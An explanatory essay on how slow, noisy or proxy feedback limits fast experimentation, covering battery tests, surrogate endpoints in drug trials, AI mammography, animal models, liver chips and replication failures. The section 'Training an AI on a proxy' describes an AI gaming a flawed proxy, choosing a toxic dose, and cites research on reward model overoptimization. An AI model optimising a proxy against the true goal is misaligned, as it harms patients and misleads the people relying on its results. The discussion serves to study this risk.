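In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* (2020), Attia, Grover and colleagues used a similar predictor to search 224 ways of charging a battery to 80% in ten minutes. A battery took about 40 days to fail, and the laboratory could test 48 at once. Testing every protocol three times would have taken 14 batches, or 560 days. Stopping each test after 100 cycles shortened a batch to four days, which would have cut the total to 56 days. Software that chose the protocols for each new batch reduced the number of batches to four, so the search took 16 days. That total doesn't include the time an earlier project spent testing the 41 batteries used to train the predictor.

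The researchers then ran nine protocols to failure, with five batteries each. The predictor tended to overestimate lifetimes, probably because these batteries had aged in storage. But the search had put 33 of the 36 pairs of protocols in the right order (a rank correlation of 0.83), which matters more for a search than predicting exact lifetimes. The best protocols charged at a nearly constant current, contrary to the usual advice to reduce the current as the battery fills.

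Newer systems try to predict the lifetimes of unfamiliar batteries. *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that was trained on public data from small cylindrical batteries and tested on 123 much larger flat ones. It needed data from the first 50 cycles of only about half of the flat batteries, and predicted the lifetimes of the rest from their charging and discharging conditions. The average error was 7.2%, although a battery counted as finished after losing only 10% of its capacity. The researchers estimate that this evaluation would take 33 days, compared with 1,333 for full testing. Farasis Energy USA supplied the batteries and funded the study, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days’ data* (2026).

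Battery life is harder to predict from early measurements when the chemistry is new. *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025) describes a model trained on 13 collections of lithium-ion data. Its predictions for similar batteries were off by about 15% on average. It made large errors on sodium-ion, zinc-ion and industrial lithium-ion batteries until the researchers retrained it on examples of each. The batteries in those examples had to be run to the end of their lives, so the first team to work on a new chemistry may still have to wait for full-length tests.

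### Ageing materials with heat

Engineers can also make a material age faster, usually by heating it. Many chemical reactions roughly double in speed for every 10 °C rise in temperature. At 40 °C above its normal temperature, the material would age about 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times as fast, so 16 years of ageing would take about one year.

Jacobson and Celina (2026), in *Use, limitations and possibilities of Arrhenius based extrapolations*, a report on plastics and rubber in nuclear power stations, warn that the doubling rule is only approximate. Engineers normally use the Arrhenius equation:

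speed-up = e^[(E / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin, and k is a physical constant. E is the activation energy, which is the energy molecules need to react. It differs between materials.

A modest error in E can make the forecast badly wrong. Swedish nuclear operators want their plants to run for up to 80 years. Their guidelines limit the speed-up to 250 times and use an E of 0.8 electronvolts when the true value is unknown. At the maximum speed-up, a test simulates 80 years of ageing in about 117 days. But if E is really 0.6, the same test speeds up ageing only 63 times, and a cable that passes has been shown to last only about 20 years.

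The forecast also fails if heat causes a different kind of damage. In *Time and Temperature Dependent Aging Mechanisms in Commercial Lithium-Ion Cells*, Ayari, Wan and colleagues (2026) repeatedly charged 33 batteries at temperatures from −10 to 45 °C. At the slower of two charging speeds, new batteries aged most slowly at about 15 °C. At high temperatures, silicon compounds in the negative electrode broke down, while at low temperatures lithium metal most likely coated the electrode. A test at 45 °C would therefore reveal little about how the battery ages in winter.

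The temperature at which the batteries aged most slowly also rose to about 30 °C by the middle of their lives. A battery at 25 °C may therefore have mostly one kind of damage at first and mostly the other later, and a short test would miss this change at any temperature.

### What makes a surrogate endpoint valid?

In a clinical trial, a proxy for the final outcome is called a surrogate endpoint. For example, a cancer trial might measure whether tumours shrink instead of how long patients live. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates in 1989. In words, his criteria are:

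- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The treatment affects the final outcome.
- The surrogate is correlated with the final outcome.
- The surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Among patients with the same surrogate result, those who had the treatment do no better or worse than those who did not.

An early measurement can correlate with the final outcome without being a reliable substitute for it. For example, people with a bacterial infection usually feel better as their fever falls, so temperature correlates with recovery. But paracetamol can lower a fever without killing any bacteria. In a trial that measured only temperature, paracetamol might look as effective as an antibiotic.

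To check a surrogate, researchers have to measure it and the final outcome in the same trials, so they have to wait for the outcome at least once. They can then compare many trials to see whether the drugs that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. Even a surrogate that passes this test may not predict the outcome for a drug that works in a new way.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), whose main results appeared in 1991, showed that drugs can improve a plausible surrogate and still raise the death rate. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats. CAST enrolled patients only after confirming that a drug suppressed their extra beats, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. Of the 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide, two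 of the drugs tested, 63 (8.3%) died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5%) on placebo.

By design, the drugs had suppressed the surrogate, extra heartbeats, in every patient. But extra beats are partly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them doesn't repair the damage. The drugs probably also caused more dangerous rhythms, which counting extra beats did not detect.

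### Cancer drugs approved on early evidence

Under the US Food and Drug Administration's accelerated approval route, introduced in 1992, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. The route has brought drugs to patients about three years earlier, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025).

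Many cancer drugs given accelerated approval have not been shown to help patients live longer or better. The American Association for Cancer Research describes a study of 46 such approvals from 2013 to 2017. Confirmatory trials showed a clinical benefit for only 43%, although the FDA converted 63% to regular approval. Companies withdrew 22%, and the other 15% were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

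A drug can win regular approval without showing such a benefit, partly because the confirmatory trial may also use a surrogate. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 confirmatory trials and found that 34 showed a survival benefit. Of the 35 that reported on quality of life, 14 showed an improvement. Some of the drugs that showed no survival benefit may still extend life, because a trial can miss the difference if it has too few patients or if those in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens.

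Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated what early access achieved for people on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older adults. About 179,000 people received a drug through accelerated approvals granted from 2012 to 2020, and 45% of them took it for a use with a demonstrated survival benefit. All the recipients together gained about 76,000 years of life, at an extra cost of $20.1 billion. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the years gained. Approval based on surrogates got a few very valuable drugs to patients early, but the surrogates were poor at distinguishing those drugs from the rest.

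### More cancers found, but how many fewer missed?

The early and late results of a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening were both favourable, but the late ones were much less striking. Nearly 106,000 women had mammograms. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI assigned each mammogram to one or two readers and marked suspicious areas.

The trial's first results, available by 2023, showed a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload, and a later analysis found that AI support had increased the number of detected cancers by 29% (ICT&Health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026). But finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

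A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next screening, and which tend to be more aggressive. Counting them required two years of follow-up, which every participant had completed by December 2025, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the comparison group had 93.

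In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a 12% reduction. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial still met its goal, which was to show that AI did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%.

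Screening detected 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. Given the number of interval cancers in each group, that works out to about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without. AI support therefore found about 76 more cancers but reduced interval cancers by only 11. Some of the other 65 might have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused symptoms. Interval cancers are also a proxy, because screening is meant to prevent deaths, which would take far longer to count.

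### Long waits change what companies study

In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) argue that companies neglect treatments that take a long time to test. They compare two prostate cancer trials that measured survival. The median follow-up needed was 12.8 months for patients whose cancer had spread and 9.1 years for patients with localised cancer. Across cancers, they found fewer trials for patients who were likely to live longer.

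Patents give companies one reason to prefer the shorter trials. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before they test a drug in people. A company that spends 5 years on testing therefore has up to 15 years of protected sales, compared with at most 5 if testing takes 15 years. Companies may also care too little about distant profits.

Regulators have long accepted surrogates for blood cancers, such as changes in blood counts, so trials can be short even when patients live for years. Budish and colleagues found a shortage of research on patients with longer expected survival in other cancers, but not in blood cancers. They estimated that US patients diagnosed in a single year lost about 890,000 years of life because of this shortage, assuming that other cancers would follow the blood cancer pattern if their trials were as short. An imperfect surrogate can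 therefore do some good by leading to research that nobody would otherwise fund.

### Training an AI on a proxy

An AI can exploit a flawed proxy just as it can exploit a simulator's mistakes. Suppose tumours shrink by 15% for each unit of a drug's dose, but high doses are toxic, so that:

months of life gained = 4 × dose − dose²

| Dose | Tumour shrinkage | Months of life gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 3 |
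| 2 | 30% | 4 |
| 3 | 45% | 3 |
| 4 | 60% | 0 |
| 5 | 75% | −5 |

If earlier trials used only doses up to 2, shrinkage and survival rose together in all of them, so shrinkage looks like an excellent proxy. But an AI that is rewarded for shrinkage and can choose any dose up to 5 will learn to choose 5. That dose has the worst survival of the five, whereas the best-scoring designs in the simulated protein search were still better than average.

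Language models show a similar pattern. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had a model write many answers and picked the one that a proxy scored highest. They used a separate, larger scoring model to represent the true quality. As they picked from more answers, the true quality first rose and then fell, following the formula:

true quality = d × (α − β × d)

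Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers, and α and β are constants. With α = 4 and β = 1, this is the same curve as in the dose example.

Early measurements were unlikely to give misleading predictions in Attia and colleagues' battery search, because it covered only 224 charging protocols for a familiar battery. An AI that could also change the materials might find a battery whose voltage curve barely changes for 100 cycles but which later fails for a reason unrelated to graphite.

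As with a simulator, trainers can correct a proxy only when real results arrive, and by then the AI may have completed many more rounds using it. The battery search ended after 16 days. Even if the laboratory had kept a few of the first batteries running until they failed at around day 40, the results would have come more than three weeks too late to correct the search. If a cancer surrogate takes six months to measure and survival takes five years, an AI could complete ten rounds of drug design before anyone learned whether the drugs from the first round had helped patients live longer.

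## Do animal models, organoids and organs-on-chips predict what happens in people?

Before a drug is first tested in people, nearly everything researchers know about its effects comes from substitutes, such as mice or human cells in a dish. An AI could get results from these substitutes within weeks, but the results are useful only if they predict what happens in people.

### Animals, organoids and chips

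An animal model is either an animal with a disease like the human one or a healthy animal used to test for a drug's side effects. In the mouse experiment described earlier, the team measured human tumours under the animals' skin for 21 days. Safety tests can take much longer. For decades, companies gave monkeys six-month courses of antibody drugs being developed for diseases other than cancer, according to the FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026). A whole animal can reveal harm in an organ nobody thought to check, but its organs and immune system differ from ours.

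An organoid is a tiny piece of tissue that researchers grow in three dimensions from stem cells or a patient's own cells. Researchers can add a drug and see whether the cells die, stop growing or behave differently. Growing an organoid takes from a week or two to several months, depending on the organ. A spheroid is a simpler ball of cells. Both can be made entirely from human cells, but they usually have no blood vessels or immune system.

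An organ-on-a-chip keeps fluid moving past its cells, as blood does in the body. In *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022) tested a liver chip made by the company Emulate. The chip is a piece of clear, flexible polymer with two narrow channels, one above the other, separated by a porous membrane. The upper channel holds the main type of liver cell. The lower one holds three other types, including immune cells and the cells that line the liver's blood vessels.

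The researchers spent six days preparing each chip and then exposed it to a drug for about a week. They measured how much albumin the liver cells made, since healthy cells make a lot of this blood protein, and how much of an enzyme leaked out of damaged cells. They also looked for injured cells under a microscope. One round therefore takes about two weeks, no faster than the quickest mouse experiments.

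### Why a better model can beat a faster one

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a drug damages the liver, researchers can again measure a test's sensitivity (the share of harmful drugs it flags) and specificity (the share of safe drugs it passes). When the result is a matter of degree, they can use the correlation between results in the model and in people, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly.

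*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) uses this correlation to measure predictive validity, which is how well a model system predicts results in people. A mouse test can be reliable, giving the same answer every time, and still have no predictive validity.

They argue that raising the correlation by just 0.1 can be worth more than screening ten or even a hundred times as many compounds. For example, suppose a team screens 1,000 compounds in mice and tries the best one in people, where only the top 1% of compounds would work. If the results in both species follow a bell curve, then on average:

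result in people = correlation × result in mice

Scores in mice and in people are measured in standard deviations above the average compound. The best of 1,000 compounds scores about 3.2 in mice. If the correlation between mouse and human scores is 0.4, its expected score in people is 1.3, well short of the 2.3 it needs to be in the top 1%. Individual compounds vary around that expected score, so it still has a 13% chance of working. The table gives the chance for other cases.

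| Correlation between mice and people | Chance that the best of 1,000 works | Chance that the best of 10,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 13% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 65% | 88% |

At a correlation of 0.4, screening ten times as many compounds raises the chance of success from 13% to 20%. Raising the correlation to 0.5 increases the chance slightly more, with no extra screening. When the model is very poor, screening more compounds helps very little. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the chance of success to 4.4%, whereas screening a hundred times as many compounds at 0.1 raises it only to 2.9%.

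Researchers in a laboratory would immediately notice a tenfold increase in throughput. Scannell and Bosley think most drug researchers would consider a change of 0.1 in the correlation small, or be unable to detect it. Managers may invest in speed because they can measure it.

Several mediocre models may not make up for the lack of a good one. In one of Scannell and Bosley's calculations, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes its top-scoring tenth. With a single test whose scores have a correlation of 0.9 with results in people, a team has to screen 14 candidates for each good one it finds. With three tests in a row that each have a correlation of 0.6, it has to screen 70, and more of the candidates that pass are bad. A second test can even make decisions worse if it agrees closely with the first but poorly with results in people, so an organoid that reproduces mouse results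 may add little.

Scannell and Bosley tried to explain why the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, even though laboratory tools improved enormously. They suggest that researchers no longer need a good model once it has led to effective treatments, and move on to diseases that still lack treatments, often because the models for those diseases are poor.

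This explanation is still a hypothesis. Measuring the correlations precisely would require giving people many drugs, including ones that had failed in animals. The calculations also depend on the bell-curve assumption, although Scannell and Bosley often got similar results with other distributions.

### How often do animal results hold up?

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, combined 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. They followed 281 treatments whose first animal study was at least ten years old. Half had reached a human study, 40% had reached a randomised trial and 5% had won approval. The median time from first animal study to approval was 10 years.

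*The 5% Problem* (2026) reports that some researchers see the 5% figure as proof that animal research is exhausted, while others defend animal models as indispensable in particular fields. The figure does not measure how often animal results were correct, because a treatment can miss approval when a company drops it for commercial reasons. The reviews may also have favoured fields in which some treatments had already succeeded. For 49 of the treatments, the first animal study appeared after the first human one, so it could not have predicted the human result.

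The same paper reports a much more encouraging "86% concordance" between animal and human studies. For each treatment, the researchers calculated the ratio between the share of human studies that were positive and the share of animal studies that were positive, then averaged these ratios. The figure therefore doesn't mean that animals gave the right answer for 86% of treatments.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in such an average. Suppose one treatment succeeds in 80% of animal studies and 40% of human ones, a human-to-animal ratio of 0.5, while another succeeds in 40% of animal studies and 80% of human ones, a ratio of 2. Averages of ratios normally use logarithms, so these two average to 1, which looks like perfect agreement even though the animal studies were misleading for both treatments.

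The results by disease show how little the ratio reveals about a treatment's prospects.

| Disease area | Treatments followed | Reached a human study | Approved | Ratio of positive results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circulatory, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 1% | 0.88 |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Musculoskeletal | 13 | 100% | 15% | 0.67 |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 20% | 0.66 |

Circulatory diseases have the highest ratio in the table but almost no approvals, while cancer has a low ratio and the most approvals. Most of these groups are very small. The 20% for cancer is three treatments out of 15, and the cancer ratio also comes from only three treatments. The overall 5% is a poor guide to a cancer drug's prospects because 166 of the 281 treatments were for circulatory diseases.

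A newer review, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026), examined 1,257 studies of acute injuries in small rodents. About 20% had led to human trials for the same or a related use. Of 83 drugs that had reached trials, regulators had approved only three (3.6%) as new drugs for the use tested in rodents. Another 29 had approval for something else, as statins do, and four had succeeded with caveats. Counting all three groups as successes would raise the rate to 43%.

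Some treatments that work in animals fail in people for obvious reasons. Ineichen and colleagues describe stroke treatments tested on young, healthy animals, although most patients are old and have other illnesses. In cardiac arrest studies, animals typically received the drug after about 9.5 minutes and people after 19.4. With a cancer-killing virus, 80–100% of tumours regressed in animals, but only 0–24% did in people. Many animal studies also lacked basic safeguards against bias, which the next section discusses.

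### Harm that animals miss

The value of animal safety tests is hard to measure because companies rarely give people a drug that badly harmed animals. Researchers can count the drugs that looked safe in animals and then hurt people, but they mostly can't count the drugs that harmed animals and would have been safe in people. The FDA says that more than 90% of drugs that appear safe in animals are never approved. That figure includes drugs that don't work and excludes any good drugs that animal tests eliminated.

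How well animals reveal harm also depends on the type of harm, and reactions that involve the immune system can be especially hard to foresee. TGN1412, an antibody for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases, caused no visible harm in monkeys at up to 500 times the planned human dose. In 2006, all six healthy volunteers who received it developed a life-threatening immune reaction within minutes. The antibody's target works differently in monkeys. Animal studies of multiple sclerosis also missed a severe side effect of the drug natalizumab, because rodents don't carry the virus that causes it.

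The FDA says that laboratory tests with human blood and immune cells can now predict reactions like the one to TGN1412. But one of the papers it cites on the case is titled "Whole blood cytokine release assays are poorly predictive for TGN1412 cytokine storm". Researchers therefore have to check each test against what happened to people, even when the test uses human cells.

### The liver chip and 27 drugs

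Ewart and colleagues ran such a check on the liver chip, using 870 chips to test 27 drugs whose effects on the human liver were already known. The people running the tests did not know which drug was which. The widely quoted result is a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 100%.

Both figures come from a subset of 18 drugs that the team tested on cells from two donors. The chip flagged 13 of the 15 toxic drugs, which gives a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of about 62% to 96%, and passed all three safe drugs. Three drugs are far too few to establish a specificity of 100%, because a test that wrongly flagged half of all safe drugs would still pass all three one time in eight.

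The researchers also chose the cut-off after seeing the results. They flagged a drug as toxic if it harmed the cells at less than 375 times the highest concentration it reaches in patients' blood. They chose 375 because it caught as many toxic drugs as possible without flagging any safe ones. With a cut-off of 50, similar to one that earlier researchers had used for spheroids, and a simpler calculation of the dose, the chip flagged 12 of the 15 toxic drugs (80%) and none of the three safe ones. That 80% is probably a better guide to how the chip would do on new drugs.

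Spheroids of human liver cells had identified only 8 of the 19 toxic drugs in the set. This comparison favors the chip, because the researchers deliberately included eight drugs that spheroids were known to predict poorly. But every toxic drug in the study had gone through animal testing and still reached people, so even a sensitivity of 80% on such drugs would make the chip a useful addition to animal tests. The study can't show whether the chip could replace animal tests, because it included no drugs that those tests had correctly ruled out.

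Scannell helped estimate the chip's financial value. Liver damage causes about 13% of the safety failures in clinical trials, so catching 87% of those cases would keep about 11% of toxic drugs out of trials. The team calculated that this would raise the value of a typical set of drug projects by 2.8%, or about $3 billion a year across the industry. The calculation leaves out safe drugs that the chip would wrongly reject. Emulate, which sells the chip, employed some of the researchers.

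More recent work has focused on making chips reliable enough for regulators. In November 2025, FDA researchers and Emulate published a study of problems in measuring the standard signs of liver damage on a chip. By April 2026, a miniature liver system had reached the final stages of the FDA's qualification process, and developers were working on chips for kidney and pregnancy tissue.

Checking a new model can be much quicker than developing a drug, because researchers can test it with drugs whose effects on people are already known. *A proof-of-concept study poised to remodel the drug development process*, a commentary on the liver-chip study, reports that testing the 870 chips took 16 weeks. Scannell and Bosley recommend standard collections of known drugs for comparing models, but the supply is limited. They estimate that there are only about a thousand approved drug molecules.

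### What regulators now accept

The FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, published in April 2025, proposed gradually replacing animal safety tests with organs-on-chips, computer models and other methods, starting with antibody drugs. The agency aimed to make animal studies "the exception rather than the norm" within three to five years, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

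In December 2025, the FDA published draft guidance allowing companies to shorten the six-month monkey studies for many antibodies to three months if other safety evidence supports it. Some antibodies may need no monkey studies. This could save substantial money, because a typical antibody programme uses 144 monkeys at up to $50,000 each, or about $7 million in total. Shortening a study by three months would save only about 3% of the nine years that developing an antibody can take.

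On 21 September 2026, the FDA issued a rule that replaces terms such as "animal tests" in its regulations with "nonclinical tests". The change makes clear that companies can use other methods where appropriate. But the FDA (2026) says the rule neither bans animal studies nor changes the standard of evidence. In its April report, the agency acknowledged that validated alternatives existed for some questions, such as whether a substance causes skin allergies, but not for harm to a developing fetus or from long-term use.

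The European Commission published its *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* on 1 June 2026. It covers 15 areas, including medicines, pesticides and industrial chemicals (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU publishes roadmap to reduce reliance on animal testing*). According to EARA's *EU roadmap sets path for a gradual phase out of animal testing*, the plan is to replace animal testing gradually, and it must maintain existing safety standards.

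A company that wants to sell a drug in several countries may still have to run an animal study if one regulator requires it, which could limit the savings. Both roadmaps also concentrate on safety. A better liver test can keep researchers from giving patients a toxic drug, but it doesn't help them find a drug that cures the disease.

### Learning to cure the mouse

An AI trained on a model system learns whatever improves its score, as it would with a simulator or a surrogate endpoint. If a change to a cancer compound helps only mice, the AI will still learn to make it. Repeating the experiment won't reveal the mistake, because the compound does work better in mice.

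The mouse experiment described earlier has a bias of this kind, because the animals' immune systems do not reject human tumours. A drug that works by helping the immune system attack cancer would probably do badly in these mice. An AI trained on the results would learn to avoid such drugs, although some are very effective in patients. Similarly, an AI trained on the cardiac arrest studies might learn to choose drugs that work only in the first ten minutes, before most patients would receive them.

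An AI running two-week rounds of experiments on an organ-on-a-chip could learn from about 130 rounds during one five-year clinical trial. If the chip predicts human responses poorly, most of the AI's improvement may apply only to the chip.

Trainers can reduce the problem by combining models with different weaknesses. For example, they could reward a compound only if it shrinks tumours in mice, kills a patient's tumour cells in an organoid and leaves a human liver chip unharmed. Scannell and Bosley found that combining tests improves decisions most when each test predicts human results but correlates only weakly with the others. Requiring a compound to pass every test will also reject more good compounds, so the AI will have to propose more candidates.

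Trainers can also include old drugs with known human results in each batch and stop trusting a model that ranks them badly. This works best when the AI's new compounds resemble the old drugs. If the AI proposes a drug that works in an entirely new way, there may be no human results to check the model against. In that case, the first reliable answer will have to come from a clinical trial.

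## How do noise and irreproducible results weaken the feedback?

Any experiment, including a clinical trial, can give a wrong answer. In the mouse experiment described earlier, the treated tumours might be smaller only because those five mice happened to have slow-growing tumours. The effect might be real but depend on something peculiar to that laboratory, such as the animals' feed. The researchers might also have measured several outcomes and reported only the one that improved. Repeating the experiment helps with some of these problems more than others.

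| Source of error | Example | Does repetition cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Calliper readings vary | Yes, because the errors average out |
| Differences between laboratories or batches | One laboratory's mice eat different feed | Only if the repeats cover several laboratories or batches |
| Selective reporting | A team measures five outcomes and publishes one | Yes, if the new team picks the outcome in advance and reports it either way |
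| Weak design | The person measuring tumours knows which mice had the drug | Not if the repeat has the same flaw |

### How many extra experiments does noise cost?

Random error shrinks slowly as measurements accumulate:

error of the average = error of one measurement / √(number of measurements)

If one measurement is typically off by 20%, the average of four is off by 10% and the average of sixteen by 5%.

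The same rule applies to yes-or-no results. Suppose compound A kills the cells in 60% of cultures and compound B in 50%, but the assay gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. A will appear to work in 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of cultures, and B still in 50%. The gap between them has halved, so the team needs four times as many cultures to detect it. If the assay is wrong with probability p, the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p, and:

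increase in experiments needed ≈ 1 / (1 − 2p)²

An assay with a 10% error rate requires about 1.6 times as many experiments as one with no errors, and an assay with a 40% error rate requires 25 times as many. At 50%, the results are random, so no number of experiments is enough.

### When every measurement shares the same error

Averaging can't remove an error that all the measurements have in common. Schenk, Hernández-del-Valle and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Aware Optimization in Nominally Identical Manufacturing and Measuring Systems*, studied three 3D printers of the same brand and model. In earlier work, the team had found variation of up to 3% within a printer and up to 11% between printers. If these figures are standard deviations, then:

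error of the average = √(11² / number of printers + 3² / number of parts)

Averaging a hundred parts from one printer leaves an error of 11%, hardly better than using a single part. Averaging one part from each of ten printers reduces the error to 3.6%.

Laboratories often deal with this by putting a control in every batch. If one batch of cells grows unusually fast, the treated and untreated cells both grow faster, so the comparison between them is still valid. But some differences affect only certain drugs. In *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays*, Niepel, Hafner and colleagues (2019) gave five research centres the same cells, the same eight drugs and a detailed protocol. Repeats within one centre agreed closely, but the centres' first estimates of a drug's potency differed by up to 200-fold.

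One centre had measured ATP, a molecule that cells use for energy, instead of counting live cells. On a scale from −1 to 1, the two methods differed by 0.03 for the drug neratinib but by 0.61 for etoposide. A team that compared them only on neratinib would have wrongly concluded that they were interchangeable for every drug. Other differences in the results came from software that counted dead cells as live ones, and from uneven growth across the plates.

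To reduce the variation, the lead centre fixed its protocol and image analysis, and used robots to place the drugs in random positions on each plate, so that a bad patch of the plate no longer affected the same dose every time. Two years later, a newly trained technician there got results indistinguishable from the originals. Across all the centres, the standard error was within about 2.5-fold for 90% of the potency estimates. This is a real improvement, but it is hard to express as a single number because the earlier 200-fold gap was the worst case, which is a different measure.

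Software can also model the differences that remain. Schenk and colleagues estimate each printer's noise separately, then decide whether to pool the printers' data or optimise each printer on its own. They report fewer redundant tests and lower material use, though in a case study of only three printers.

### Why so many positive findings are false

Even without bias, a field that tests mostly wrong ideas will publish many false findings. Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and 5% of the false ones pass by chance. The share of true ones that pass depends on the experiments' statistical power, which is their chance of detecting a real effect.

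| Power | True findings | False findings | Share of positive findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 20% | 20 | 45 | 31% |

Small experiments have low statistical power, so a laboratory that uses three mice per group instead of twelve misses more real effects, and its positive results are less trustworthy.

Selective reporting makes this worse. If researchers measure three unrelated outcomes and report whichever looks positive, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 14% (1 − 0.95³). At 80% power, a little under 40% of positive findings would then be true.

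An honest repeat removes most such errors. If another team retests the 125 positive findings in the first row with the same power, 64 true ones and about 2 false ones pass, so 97% of those that pass are true. The retest also discards 16 true findings. If both the original studies and the retest had 20% power, only 4 true findings and about 2 false ones would remain.

### What happened when researchers repeated published experiments?

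*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, by Errington, Denis and colleagues, describes the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. Outside reviewers approved each protocol before work began. The project finished only 50 of the experiments. The original papers often left out details of the method, and some scientists didn't share their data or materials.

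*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* reported the results in 2021. Where the original experiment had found an effect, the median effect in the replication was 85% smaller. Only 43% of these replications found a statistically significant effect in the same direction, compared with about 87% expected if the original results were accurate. On a combined test of five criteria, 40% of positive effects and 80% of null effects replicated, for an overall rate of 46%.

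A Brazilian project repeated ordinary biomedical experiments rather than famous ones. Its paper, *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, first released in 2025, covers three common methods: a test of cell survival, a test of gene activity and a maze that measures anxiety in rodents. Several laboratories attempted most of the experiments without knowing the original result. For the 45 experiments with at least one valid replication, the success rate was 20% to 44%, depending on the definition of success. The median difference between treated and control groups was 80% in the original papers and 8% in the replications.

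Many findings in other fields also fail to replicate. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* (2025) found that 28% of studies replicated. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports on SCORE, a large project whose results came out this year.

Irreproducible results are less of a problem among claims important enough for other scientists to build on. Researchers traced 1,006 major claims about fruit-fly immunity through the later literature and found that 61% had been confirmed and only 7% contradicted, including some that the researchers refuted themselves. But another 24% had never been independently tested. The team tested 14 such claims, chosen because they were easy to check, and half failed. A field can correct its important mistakes and still leave many others in the literature for an AI to learn from.

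### Does a failed replication mean the finding was false?

Scientists disagree about what a failed replication means. The original result may have been a fluke, it may hold only under narrower conditions than anyone realised, or the second team may have made a mistake in the experiment. The cancer project itself warns that a failure to replicate doesn't disprove a finding.

In the Brazilian project, 95% of replications departed from the planned protocol at least once, often because cells or animals behaved unexpectedly, and the teams had little chance to practise. An experienced laboratory might therefore have succeeded where these teams failed. However, the replications agreed with one another somewhat better than with the originals, which suggests that part of the problem lay in the published results. Replications that the project rejected as invalid also succeeded about as often as those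 it accepted, so poor execution is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reanalysed SCORE's 274 effects and found that one original study and one replication of typical size seldom provide enough information for a firm conclusion. Methods that combine the two studies and correct for bias in the original found evidence of an effect in 59–81% of the pairs. The combined estimates were much closer to the replication's effect size than to the original's.

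A laboratory that wants to use a finding has less reason than the original researchers to care whether an effect seen in only one laboratory is real there. Either way, the effect is a poor basis for the next round of experiments.

Better records would make some of these disputes easier to resolve. The Brazilian team copied results into its main spreadsheet by hand, and after a later check it revised the data for 26 replications, 18% of the total. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) recommends that automated laboratories keep the raw readings, calibration details and timestamps behind every result, but doesn't measure how much this helps.

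A quality check can also keep software from learning from a bad measurement. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an AI agent running a laboratory tried the same experiment twice, and both times a peak in the instrument's reading was too wide to pass the check. At the operator's request, the agent started a third attempt, whose result would be passed on only if it met the standard. This safeguard is sensible because the check concerns the width of the peak rather than the yield. Repeating experiments until the yield looked good would automate selective reporting.

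### Noise multiplies the wait

Suppose each of the mouse project's five rounds ends in a yes-or-no decision, and each result has a one-in-four chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent and the team repeats every experiment and goes with the majority, its chance of making all five decisions correctly improves as follows:

| Repeats per round | Chance that one decision is wrong | Chance that all five are right |
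|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 24% |
| 3 | 16% | 43% |
| 9 | 5% | 78% |

Running nine repeats side by side keeps each round at six weeks and the project at thirty weeks, but it uses nine times as many mice. Running them one after another would take 54 weeks per round and more than five years in all.

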